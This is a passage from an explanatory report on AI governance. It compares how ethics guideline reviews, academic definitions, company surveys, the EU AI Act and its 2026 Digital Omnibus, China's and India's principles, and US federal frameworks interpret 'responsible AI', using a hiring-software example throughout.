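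The counts also depend on how terms were sorted. "Safety", "security" and "precaution" went under non-maleficence, and "well-being", "peace" and "common good" under beneficence. "Non-discrimination" went under justice and fairness, even though discrimination is one of the main harms that guidelines cover. A guideline that only prohibited companies from discriminating would count towards fairness and not towards preventing harm. Freedom and autonomy (34 documents), sustainability (14) and dignity (13) also had their own categories, although someone with the values-led view might well count them as goods to promote.

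Jobin and colleagues read the documents and found that most guidelines focus on how to preserve privacy, dignity and autonomy in spite of AI, and largely neglect whether AI could promote them. This judgement about framing is harder to check than a count, but it is better evidence because it bears much more directly on whether "responsible AI" means promoting values or preventing harm.

Two later reviews sorted the principles differently. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020) compared 36 prominent documents and grouped the 47 principles it found into eight themes. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) identified 17 principles in 200 documents from 37 countries, dated from 2014 to 2022.

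| | Jobin and colleagues, 84 documents | Fjeld and colleagues, 36 documents | Corrêa and colleagues, 200 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing harm | Non-maleficence: 60 (71%) | Safety and security: 81% | Same category as doing good |
| Doing good | Beneficence: 41 (49%) | Promotion of human values: 69% | Same category as preventing harm |
| Fairness | 68 (81%) | 100% | About three-quarters |
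| Democracy | No category | No category | Same category as freedom and autonomy |
| Solidarity | 6 (7%) | No category | No category |

The gap between preventing harm and doing good is much smaller in the second column, partly because "human values" covers more than beneficence and "safety and security" covers less than non-maleficence. The largest of the three reviews doesn't measure this gap because it counts beneficence and non-maleficence as one principle.

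Fairness is the clearest point of agreement. Democracy is much less prominent, although advocates of the values-led reading, such as Allen and colleagues, put it at the centre. The 84 documents discuss it under other headings. For example, a few guidelines link transparency to democratic participation, and one includes self-determination by democratic means in autonomy. The six documents that mention solidarity mostly do so when discussing jobs, where they call for a strong social safety net.

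These figures describe what particular organisations published. Jobin and colleagues included documents in English, German, French, Italian and Greek. The United States and the United Kingdom produced 34 of the 84 documents, and no African or South American country was represented separately. Every document counts equally, so a blog post by the video game software company Unity has the same weight as the guidelines of the European Union's expert group. The 200 documents in the 2023 review also came mostly from Western Europe, North America and Asia, according to Nanowerk's *Researchers measure global consensus over the ethical use of AI*.

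### Definitions from literature reviews

Guidelines often use the phrase "responsible AI" without defining responsibility, and academic papers rarely define it either. In *Towards a Definition of a Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, Göllner, Tropmann-Frick and Brumen (2024) narrowed 10,313 search results from four databases to 254 papers from 2020 and 2021, only five of which set out what makes AI "responsible". In *Responsible AI: Portraits with Intelligent Bibliometrics*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024) gathered 17,799 articles on the subject, of which only 380, or about 2%, used the term.

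Both teams proposed their own definitions, as did Vassilakopoulou, Parmiggiani and colleagues (2022) in *Responsible AI*, the introduction to a special issue of an information systems journal. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, also includes a working definition.

| Source | What responsible AI is | What the definition includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
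| Göllner and colleagues | A type of AI | Fairness, accountability, explainability, privacy, security and users' trust | Who is responsible, benefits to society, whether to build the system |
| Vassilakopoulou and colleagues | A practice | A human-centred approach, trustworthiness, fundamental human values | Which values, which harms, how to test for either |
| Zhang and colleagues | An "ecosystem" of techniques and people | Human values, awareness of AI's effects on society, 13 principles such as safety and fairness | Social benefit, sustainability, democracy |
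| Stanford HAI | Practices and governance mechanisms | Safety, fairness, benefit, performing as intended | Who should benefit, who decides |

The first definition depends heavily on the search behind it. Göllner and colleagues looked for papers that contained some form of the word "privacy" together with some form of "ethic", "explain" or "trust". They concluded that responsible AI is human-centred, trustworthy, ethical, explainable, privacy-preserving and secure. Four of those six properties were search terms. A paper about AI and workers' bargaining power that never mentioned privacy could not have influenced the result.

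Göllner and colleagues also lost some values when they merged categories. One of the five earlier definitions included solidarity, dignity, social good and sustainability. They treated all four as parts of "ethics", but described ethical decision-making as fair, accountable, unbiased, well-intentioned, non-discriminating and consistent with society's laws and norms. A company could satisfy that description with CV software that does nothing for solidarity or the environment.

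Vassilakopoulou and colleagues avoid these problems by defining responsible AI as something people do. They say that it is not a special category of AI product, and that humans are ultimately responsible for the consequences. The practice includes identifying undesirable uses of AI, so it can include Dignum's question of whether to build a system at all. But the definition's phrase "fundamental human values" could mean almost anything, and a vendor could endorse this definition as easily as Dignum's from 2019. Vassilakopoulou and colleagues do warn against letting the term become a rhetorical tool for ethics washing.

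The review also helps explain why the definitions differ so much. Computer scientists tend to treat responsible AI as a set of verifiable requirements. Researchers in human-computer interaction treat it as an approach to design that keeps people in control. Philosophers treat it as a moral assessment of how and why people use AI. The computer scientists' approach suits the harm-led reading best, because an engineer can test whether a hiring tool meets a requirement. The philosophers' approach can more easily support the conclusion that nobody should use the tool.

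None of the four definitions gives much guidance on what to do when the things it lists conflict. Stanford HAI cites recent experiments in which training techniques that improved one aspect of responsible AI made others worse. For instance, improving privacy reduced fairness. Stanford HAI reports that no framework exists for handling these trade-offs.

### What researchers measure

Definitions can include broad aims, but researchers mostly measure a narrower set of properties. In *Responsible AI measures dataset for ethics evaluation of AI systems*, Rismani and colleagues (2025) collected 791 measures from 257 computing papers published between 2011 and 2023. The measures cover 11 ethical principles, but the team found in a companion analysis that most concern four of them: fairness, transparency, privacy and trust. Most also assess a model or its outputs, while few assess how the parts of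 a larger system interact, and many are only distantly related to the harm a person experiences. In the hiring example, a researcher could choose from many ways to compare men's and women's scores, but would find much less help judging whether rejected applicants can get a fair hearing.

The definition in the *AI Index Report 2026* shows a similar narrowing. It includes the word "beneficial", but none of the 14 dimensions that follow is about benefit as such. They include privacy, robustness, security and explainability, and some that the values-led reading also emphasises, such as human agency and the ability to contest decisions. The report's count of research papers covers only four topics. Six leading AI conferences accepted 1,521 papers on responsible AI in 2025, up 19% in a year. Of these, 641 dealt with security and safety, 462 with fairness and bias, 405 with transparency and explainability,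 and 248 with privacy and data governance; some papers counted under more than one topic.

Even for harm, developers publish test results unevenly. Stanford HAI checked which benchmark results developers had reported for seven leading models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Almost all the developers reported results on tests of general ability, such as coding. Most results were missing for nine tests of safety and responsible AI, and only Claude Opus 4.5 had results for more than two of them. Developers also run internal safety tests, but outsiders can rarely use those to compare models.

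### What companies say they do

Surveys of companies give slightly more direct evidence of what companies do. For the *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford and the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed business leaders outside China in 2024 and 2025. The share of organisations without any responsible AI policy fell from 24% to 11%. Average maturity rose from 2.0 to 2.3 on a four-point scale, where 2 means a company is still integrating its practices and 4 means they are fully working.

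The survey also shows that companies' concerns differ from the priorities in published guidelines. In 2025, 74% of respondents considered inaccuracy a relevant risk, and 71% were working to reduce it. Nearly every guideline mentions equity and fairness, but 30% of respondents considered it a relevant risk and 22% were working on it, down from 29% a year earlier. Some companies may have little reason to worry about discrimination, such as those that use AI to predict when their machines need repair.

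*Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2024), a study by Stanford and the consulting firm Accenture, surveyed executives at 1,000 large organisations in early 2024. It distinguishes organisational maturity (such as policies, training and support from senior managers) from operational maturity (the measures a company has taken to reduce particular risks). Nine per cent of organisations reached the top level of organisational maturity, but only 0.8% reached the top operational level, and none reached both.

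A company's operational score depends on which risks it recognises. Reuel and colleagues asked each respondent only about measures for the risks it had selected. They gave each measure 100 points if it was in full operation and zero otherwise, then averaged the points. A company that recognises one risk and fully operates all four measures listed for it would score 100. A company that recognises three risks and fully operates eight of the 12 listed measures would score 67, although it operates twice as many. Companies that recognised more risks did tend to score lower. Reuel and colleagues suggest that more risks make the work more complex, which is plausible, but the scoring method may be part of the reason.

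This method also frames values in terms of risk. The survey's "societal and environmental wellbeing" dimension includes positive social contributions and democratic values, but a company gets credit for work in such an area only if it has first identified a related risk.

Both surveys rely on what companies say about themselves. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may give answers that make them look good, so the gap between policies and practice could be larger than reported. More of their respondents saw responsible AI as a way to increase revenue (49.3%) than as necessary for keeping their systems safe and secure (42.5%).

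### Whose priorities count

The people who write definitions may have different priorities from the people affected by AI. *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 743 people chosen to represent the US population, 755 crowdworkers (people paid to do small online tasks) and 175 AI practitioners. On average, practitioners rated responsible AI values as less important than the public did, and they emphasised different ones.

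Within the public, women and Black respondents considered these values more important than other respondents did. Whether respondents put fairness first depended more on their political views than on whether they had experienced discrimination, with liberal respondents more likely to prioritise it. So a company can't assume it will learn what the public wants by consulting only its engineers, or only one affected group.

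The practitioner sample was small and the study covered one country. Survey respondents can also easily call a value important when they don't have to give anything up for it. Still, the results are a reason to ask who helped write a definition, as Raso did of the Montréal Declaration.

### Responsible AI in China and India

China and India both use the term in national policy, and neither country's usage fits the two readings neatly. In June 2019 a committee of experts set up by the Chinese government published *Governance Principles for a New Generation of AI*, subtitled *Develop Responsible AI*. Its eight principles are harmony and friendliness, fairness and justice, inclusiveness and sharing, respect for privacy, safety and controllability, shared responsibility, open collaboration, and agile governance.

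Many of the principles promote values. They include improving the common well-being of humanity through AI, reducing differences between regions and helping vulnerable groups adapt. The principles also cover harms, including bias, misuse and violations of privacy. But public participation in government isn't one of their aims, so they promote social goods without the political liberties that Allen and colleagues want to protect.

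Foreign texts can influence a country's researchers more than national ones do. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics*, a review of Chinese academic writing, found 110 papers that referred to ethical guidelines. Of these, 21 cited the 2019 principles, 40 cited the European Union's ethics guidelines and 43 cited its data protection law.

India's main early text is *Responsible AI for All*, which the government's policy institute, NITI Aayog, published in 2021. It bases its principles on the Indian constitution, and therefore on rights that citizens already have. The seven principles are safety and reliability, equality, inclusivity and non-discrimination, privacy and security, transparency, accountability, and the protection and reinforcement of positive human values. Most of these could appear on a list of harms to avoid, but the last also includes promoting values.

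In November 2025 India's IT ministry published the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which have seven principles called "sutras". Several are familiar, such as fairness and accountability, but one, "Innovation over Restraint", gives responsible innovation priority over caution, other things being equal. The guidelines also recommend a risk assessment framework suited to India and a national database of AI incidents, but don't propose a separate AI law for now.

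One can defend this sutra by measuring harm against a different baseline. Suppose a district has one doctor for 10,000 people, and a diagnostic tool would catch 50 serious illnesses a year that the doctor would miss. Delaying the tool for a year leaves those patients no worse off than they are today, but it harms them if the baseline is how much better off they could have been with the tool. The argument is much weaker for a tool that mainly saves its owner money, such as the CV software, because the people who bear the risk get little of the benefit.

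A count of principles would probably miss the preference for innovation over restraint in the Indian guidelines. A researcher using the 11 categories from the 2019 review could record fairness, accountability and safety, but would have no obvious category for this preference.

### From documents to conduct

Suppose two companies publish the same principles, but one cancels its CV software after applicants object and the other sells the software unchanged. They would look identical in any count of guidelines. Nanowerk reports that most of the 200 documents in the 2023 review state principles without practical ways to carry them out, so these documents give readers little help in telling such companies apart.

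Country indexes try to avoid this problem by looking for laws and institutions. The second edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI, released in July 2026, compares 135 countries. The Global Center on AI Governance, the South African organisation that produces the index, says more than 150 researchers helped collect and check the evidence. Its announcement, *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, reports that laws, strategies and international commitments are spreading faster than the institutions needed to enforce them. It also reports that governments are funding AI skills while neglecting workers' rights, and are failing to prevent unacceptable uses such as surveillance. The first edition found a similar gap. According to the Center's 2024 summary, 39% of countries had a national AI strategy, but most of these strategies were not enforceable.

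Choosing what to index also means choosing a definition of responsible AI. The Global Index starts from human rights. *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025), from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, puts democracy at the centre, which the reviews of guidelines mostly did not. It ranks 80 countries, with Canada, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom at the top.

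An index measures conduct only indirectly, and it can go out of date quickly. Stanford HAI reports that the first edition of the Global Index gave the United States and Canada the highest scores for measures against AI bias, based on answers researchers collected up to February 2024. Since then, the US EEOC has planned to withdraw its four-fifths guidelines. A low score can also mislead, since a country may have few rules about AI simply because it has little AI.

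In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2019) compared 22 guidelines and concluded that AI ethics has no means of enforcing its own norms. He cites an experiment by Andrew McNamara and colleagues that tested whether reading a code of ethics affects how people say they would act in ethically difficult situations at work. The participants were 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, some of whom were shown the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body. Those who had seen the code gave much the same answers as those who had not. The situations were hypothetical and nobody faced a penalty for a bad answer, so the experiment provides little evidence about rules that an employer or a regulator enforces.

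## The European Union: from ethics guidelines to the AI Act

The European Union first based its definition of acceptable AI on fundamental rights, then turned it into a law organised by risk. In 2019, an expert group advising the European Commission, the EU's executive, published voluntary ethics guidelines. In 2024, the EU adopted the AI Act, which bans a few uses of AI, regulates a longer list of risky ones and leaves most others unregulated.

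### The 2019 guidelines

The High-Level Expert Group on AI, whose members included Dignum, wrote guidelines for "trustworthy AI". The first draft drew more than 500 comments, and the group presented the final version in April 2019. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), trustworthy AI is lawful, respects ethical principles and values, and is robust, meaning that it works reliably in its technical and social setting. The CV software that favours graduates of elite universities could be lawful and robust but still unethical.

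The guidelines start from fundamental rights and derive four principles from them: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability, which means that people can understand how a system reaches its results. The experts then turned the principles into seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
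- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

Preventing harm is only one of the four principles, and some of the requirements go well beyond it. For example, the well-being requirement is that AI should benefit everyone, including future generations. The fairness requirement includes involving affected people throughout a system's life.

To make the requirements usable, the group wrote an assessment list. Organisations tried it out between June and December 2019 and gave feedback through a survey, interviews and an online forum. The final version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), appeared in July 2020 as a web tool and a document. It is a checklist for self-assessment, so a vendor of hiring software could learn from it that applicants had no say in the design and still sell the software.

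### A law organised by risk

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* contrasts the EU's binding rules with the ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations that make up most initiatives elsewhere. The Act's aims include protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, but also improving the EU's internal market, supporting innovation and encouraging people to adopt trustworthy AI.

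The AI Act defines risk in the usual way, as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, contains 68 definitions, but it doesn't define "harm" or give a formula for combining likelihood with severity. Damage to health, property or the environment has to be serious to count as a "serious incident", whereas any breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights counts if an AI system's malfunction leads to it.

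Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* describes the Act's four tiers of risk. The Act prohibits uses with unacceptable risk, regulates high-risk uses tightly, imposes transparency duties on limited-risk uses and leaves minimal-risk uses mostly alone. Most AI falls into the lower tiers. *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives spam filters, product suggestions and computer games as examples. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules.

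### Values that became bans

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) bans, among other things, certain kinds of social scoring, building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures of faces, and inferring people's emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons. These bans are the closest thing in the Act to the firm limits defenders of rights want, because a company can't justify a banned practice by pointing to its benefits.

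Even so, their scope depends on technical definitions. Emotion recognition, for instance, means inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as face or voice data. An employer may not use software that guesses how workers feel from webcam footage, but the ban doesn't cover software that does so from the wording of their emails.

In 2026, the EU added two bans to the AI Act through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, justifies the bans by citing dignity, autonomy and private life as well as psychological harm.

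These bans forbid anyone to sell a system designed to produce such material. If a system has other purposes, selling it is illegal only when the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A company with a general-purpose image generator therefore complies by mitigating the risk, for example by training the model to refuse requests for such material and filtering its output. The company's obligation is closer to a duty to manage risk, although the value remains a firm limit for people who use the generator.

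### Which systems are high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an outside safety check under EU law, such as certain medical devices. Or its purpose can be on a list in the Act's third annex, which covers eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services
- law enforcement
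- migration
- justice

The Commission reviews the list every year.

Software that scores job applicants is on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples, describes a tool that compares CVs with a job description and produces a ranking such as the "top 5 candidates". The tool counts as high-risk even if recruiters can override the ranking, because the scores are a main input to their decision. A tool that only schedules interviews or confirms a lawyer's bar membership is exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task. The exemption never applies to a listed system that profiles people, according to *High risk AI systems*, guidance from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

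A system's risk category depends on what it is for. A CV ranker that selects men and women at equal rates and one that hardly ever selects women are both "high-risk", so legislators, not vendors, make the initial judgement about risk. The boundaries are not fully settled, because the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

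### The vendor's duties

The company that develops the hiring software and sells it under its own name is the "provider", and the employer that uses it is the "deployer". The Omnibus delayed the start of the duties described here and in the next part to 2 December 2027.

The provider has to run a risk management system throughout the software's life. Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, the work goes roughly like this:

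1. Identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The hiring software might reject women more often than equally qualified men.
2. Estimate those risks in normal use and in foreseeable misuse, such as a recruiter rejecting everyone below a certain score without reading their CVs.
3. Reduce the risks through design as far as is technically feasible. Add controls for what remains, and give employers information and, where appropriate, training.
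4. Test the software before selling it, against measures and thresholds chosen in advance.
5. Check that the remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, is "acceptable".
6. Collect data after the sale and repeat the process when new risks appear.

Other articles turn values into engineering requirements. The vendor must use training data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and must look for biases that could lead to discrimination. It must design the software so that people can oversee it effectively and so that the software meets standards of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The vendor must also keep technical documentation.

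Article 9 covers only risks that the vendor can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. This makes sense for a manufacturer, which can't control everything its customers do, but it excludes many of the questions that someone with the values-led view would ask first, such as whether software should rank applicants at all. The vendor must keep the software off the market if it can't make the remaining risk acceptable, but the objection that ranking people is the wrong way to hire them isn't grounds for refusal under Article 9.

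Article 9 also doesn't specify who decides what is acceptable. For hiring software, the vendor will mostly decide, because it checks its own compliance before the sale. Among the uses in the annex, only biometric systems currently involve an outside assessment body. National authorities can investigate hiring software after the sale.

### The employer's duties and the rights assessment

The employer must follow the vendor's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the software and tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system. An employer that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a CV ranker can also acquire the provider's duties, because it has changed the system's intended purpose.

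The Act's most direct link to the rights in the 2019 guidelines is the fundamental rights impact assessment, which some deployers must complete before first using a high-risk system. Article 27 of the Act requires it of public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It does not cover ordinary private employers, so a supermarket chain need not assess how the hiring software affects rights, even if it uses the software on far more people than a city council that must do the assessment.

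The council's assessment would have six parts:

| What the council must describe | What it might write |
|---|---|
| The process in which it will use the system | The software ranks applicants for office jobs, and recruiters read the top 50 CVs |
| How long and how often | Two years, for about 40 vacancies a year |
| Who is likely to be affected | All applicants, particularly disabled people and people returning from parental leave |
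| The specific risks of harm to them | The software may mistake a career break for a lack of commitment |
| Human oversight | A recruiter reads a random sample of rejected CVs every month |
| What happens if the risks materialise | Applicants can complain, and the head of personnel can suspend the software |

This assessment covers the council's procedures and its arrangements for complaints as well as the software. But the council still assesses the effect on people in terms of the "risks of harm" they face. It doesn't have to show that the software advances equality or explain why it needs software at all. Article 27 doesn't require it to consult applicants. It has to notify the national authority of the results but doesn't need approval to go ahead.

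The assessment's value will depend partly on how broadly deployers interpret "rights". *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (Lasek-Markey and Hogan, 2025) counts 23 rights that the Act identifies and argues that AI may affect others. It also draws attention to people who face several kinds of disadvantage at once. The council might find similar selection rates for men and women, and for disabled and non-disabled applicants, yet miss that the software hardly ever selects disabled women.

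The Act gives rejected applicants some protection even where no assessment is necessary. They can complain to a national authority. If a decision based on a listed high-risk system significantly affects them, they can also ask the employer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. But the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so applicants probably can't rely on this right to an explanation yet.

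### What happened to the seven requirements

Comparing the guidelines with the Act shows which parts of trustworthy AI became law:

| Requirement in 2019 | Related ban | Duties for high-risk systems | Voluntary or absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Harmful manipulation | Design for human oversight | Empowering people as an aim in itself |
| Technical robustness and safety | None | Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, testing | Little |
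| Privacy and data governance | Indiscriminate collection of face images | Data quality; privacy is mostly left to data protection law | Little |
| Transparency | None | Instructions, documentation, explanations of some decisions | Transparent business models |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Certain social scoring | Checks for bias | Diverse design teams, involving affected people |
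| Societal and environmental well-being | None | Few direct duties | Most of it, including environmental sustainability |
| Accountability | None | Records, monitoring, complaints, fines | Little |

The 2019 requirements that carried over most fully into the Act are those an engineer can build into a system or an inspector can check in its documentation. The Omnibus describes the high-risk rules as addressing bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency, which are all defects in a system. It is harder to treat a failure to involve affected people or benefit society as a defect of this kind. The Act encourages organisations to pursue these two goals through voluntary codes of conduct, which can also include elements of the 2019 guidelines. For a vendor of hiring software, consulting applicants is therefore still voluntary, much as it was in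 2019.

The Act now promotes one value, AI literacy, less strongly than when it took effect. It originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The Omnibus requires them only to take measures that support its development, and specifies that they needn't guarantee any particular level. Legislators cited the burden on smaller companies as one reason for the change.

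### Does product-safety law suit fundamental rights?

Much of the Act's framework comes from product-safety law, under which a manufacturer identifies hazards, reduces them and certifies that the rest are acceptable. Critics argue that this approach doesn't suit rights. KASTEL's *Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept under the EU AI Act*, a German research project with Carnegie Mellon University, notes that "risk" implies quantities, whereas assessing a threat to a fundamental right calls for qualitative judgement.

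Suppose the vendor decides that its software may wrongly reject at most 3% of qualified applicants. It tests the software on 10,000 qualified applicants, including 200 who have long gaps in their CVs because of a disability. The software wrongly rejects 2% of the other 9,800, or 196 people, and 20% of the 200, or 40 people. The overall error rate is 236 out of 10,000, or 2.36%, so the software passes. But it is ten times as likely to reject a qualified applicant from the smaller group, and the low overall rate does not rebut a discrimination claim by someone in that group.

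The vendor could set a separate threshold for each group, and its duty to look for bias should lead it to compare the groups. But choosing each threshold is a value judgement, like any decision about acceptable risk. Companies can use technical standards to show that they comply with the Act. A standards committee can specify how to measure the gap between groups, but it has no special authority to decide how much unequal treatment is acceptable.

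To find the gap, the vendor needs to know which applicants are disabled, but data protection law restricts the use of health data, so privacy conflicts with fairness. Providers of high-risk systems could already use such sensitive data to detect and correct bias if no other data would do, provided they limited access and deleted the data afterwards. The Omnibus extends this permission to deployers and to providers of other systems, but does not require them to look for bias.

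Defenders of the Act's approach can reply that it makes duties enforceable. Hagendorff complained that AI ethics could not enforce its own norms, which is much less true of the Act. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for a prohibited practice, and €15 million or 3% for breaking most other duties, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. Large companies face whichever figure is higher. Under the Omnibus, companies slightly too big to count as small or medium-sized now face the lower figure for breaches other than prohibited practices. For such a vendor with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fine for failing to manage risks is €3 million instead of €15 million.

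The Act's documentation requirements may matter more than its fines. Product-safety law is a poor way to define people's rights, but the records it requires can provide evidence that those rights were violated. A disabled applicant who suspects discrimination can rarely see how the software treated anyone else, but public bodies that enforce equality law can obtain the vendor's documentation through the national authority if they need it for their work. They can then apply discrimination law, under which the vendor's 3% threshold is no defence in itself.

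### Human rights as a list of risks

Some practitioners think rights and risk management fit together well. *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks* (Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AIES conference on AI, ethics and society, calls international human rights a "reliable and durable risk taxonomy", meaning that a company can look for risks by going through the established list of rights and asking how its system might affect each one. Courts and United Nations bodies have spent decades interpreting these rights, so the company doesn't have to invent its own categories.

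For the hiring software, the list would include non-discrimination and privacy, which most vendors would think of anyway. It would also include freedom of expression, which might prompt a vendor to ask whether a background check that searches social media penalises applicants for their political opinions.

Allison-Hope and colleagues also offer a way to judge severity, which the Act leaves undefined. They recommend three criteria from the United Nations' guiding principles on business and human rights: how many people a harm affects, how grave it is and whether anyone can put it right. A wrongful rejection that a recruiter reverses the next day is less severe than one that an applicant discovers after the company has filled the job. If many employers use the same software, an error affects more people and leaves each of them with fewer alternatives. Allison-Hope and colleagues criticise the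 Act for not referring to the UN principles, because companies may end up with incompatible methods.

The paper's evidence is professional experience, in the form of insights that experts find themselves repeating when they give advice. Four of its five authors worked at Google during the project. The advice may still be right, but this evidence doesn't show that companies using a list of rights find more problems than companies using a different list.

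Under this approach, a company could also go through the list conscientiously and still treat an applicant's legal claim to non-discrimination as one consideration among several, rather than as a requirement, when it decides which risks to accept.

Allison-Hope and colleagues would also treat broader aims, such as democracy and public health, as part of the enjoyment of human rights. They want frameworks to present that enjoyment as an outcome AI can contribute to, which would bring some of the values-led reading back into risk assessment. Article 27 only requires the council to list the rights its software might damage, not those it might help people exercise.

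### The Digital Omnibus and what applies in December 2026

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and the amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have started. The official reasons for postponing them were that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the necessary authorities. The timetable is now as follows:

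| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans and the duty on AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including telling people when they are dealing with an AI system |
| 2 December 2026 | The two new bans; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses in the annex, including hiring, and the rights assessment (originally 2 August 2026) |
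| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

The Omnibus also made the rights assessment easier to complete. Deployers that have already done a data protection assessment can now refer to it or copy the relevant parts, and the Commission's AI Office must provide a questionnaire that allows for this. This avoids duplicated work, but a council could be tempted to reuse its privacy analysis and give little thought to discrimination.

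In December 2026, the vendor of the hiring software may not use prohibited practices and must support its staff's AI literacy. If applicants talk to a chatbot, the vendor must make sure they know it is one. Data protection and equality law still apply. But the AI Act does not yet require the vendor to manage the risk of discrimination or the council to assess it.

For some software this will remain true after December 2027. If the vendor has lawfully sold even one copy by then, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. Software intended for public authorities is an exception and must comply by August 2030. The rule spares companies from redesigning existing products, but it also gives a vendor that discovers a bias in its old software a reason not to fix it if the fix would require a significant design change.

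## US civilian government: a bill of rights, a risk framework and agency rules

The US federal government published one document based on rights and another based on risk within four months, while the European Union took five years to get from a set of rights to a law organised by risk. In October 2022 the White House issued the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which starts from civil rights and democracy. In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, issued the AI Risk Management Framework. Neither was binding, but in March 2024 the White House's budget office drew on both to write rules that federal agencies had to follow. The Trump administration replaced those rules in April 2025.

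### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

The *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, published by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in 2022, has the stated purpose of supporting policies that "protect civil rights and promote democratic values". It covers automated systems that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services.

Suppose a federal agency uses software to recommend whether to approve claims for a disability benefit. Under the Blueprint's five principles, claimants should be able to expect the following:

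- Safe and effective systems: the agency tests the software before using it, and may decide not to use it at all.
- Algorithmic discrimination protections: the software doesn't treat claimants worse because of characteristics such as race or sex.
- Data privacy: the agency collects only the data it needs, and claimants have a say in how it uses them.
- Notice and explanation: claimants know that the agency uses the software and why it reached a result.
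- Human alternatives, consideration and fallback: claimants can opt out where appropriate, and can reach a person who is able to correct a mistake.

*Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (Hendrix, 2022) quotes the Blueprint's aim of using technology "in ways that reinforce our highest values", while *White House Reveals Long-Anticipated 'AI Bill of Rights'* (2022), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, calls the approach "harms-based". Both descriptions fit, because the Blueprint's purpose is to advance values but most of its principles protect people from harm. It has no principle that the government should use AI to strengthen democracy, as Allen and colleagues would want. A risk assessment would be most likely to miss the last two principles, because they give claimants the power to find out about the software and take their case to a person.

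The Blueprint has no legal force and isn't government policy. *AI Bill of Rights Provides Actionable Instructions for Companies, Agencies, and Legislators* (Winters, 2022), an analysis for the privacy group EPIC, quotes the Blueprint's statement that it creates no enforceable legal right. Even if the agency had denied a claimant all five protections, the claimant could not have sued under the Blueprint.

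### NIST's risk framework

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* is also voluntary and open to any organisation. It associates responsible AI with human centricity, social responsibility and sustainability. Social responsibility means that an organisation answers for the effects of its decisions on society and the environment. Sustainability means meeting present needs without preventing future generations from meeting theirs. These values are broad, much like those in Dignum's 2019 definition.

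The framework's method, however, is risk management. NIST defines risk in the usual way, except that the consequences can include benefits. It lists seven properties of trustworthy AI:

- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

NIST warns that these properties affect one another and that organisations have to balance them. For instance, a highly secure system can still be unfair. NIST also treats fairness as more than equal results. The benefits software might be equally accurate for every group and still be unusable for some disabled claimants.

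The work itself falls under four functions, which break down into 72 items in Saxton (2026), in *NIST AI RMF 1.0*, a cross-reference for practitioners:

- Govern: the agency decides who is responsible for the benefits software and how much risk it will accept.
- Map: it works out what the software is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. By the end, it should know enough to make a first decision about whether to go ahead.
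- Measure: it tests how often the software wrongly recommends refusing a claim, and whether some groups fare worse than others.
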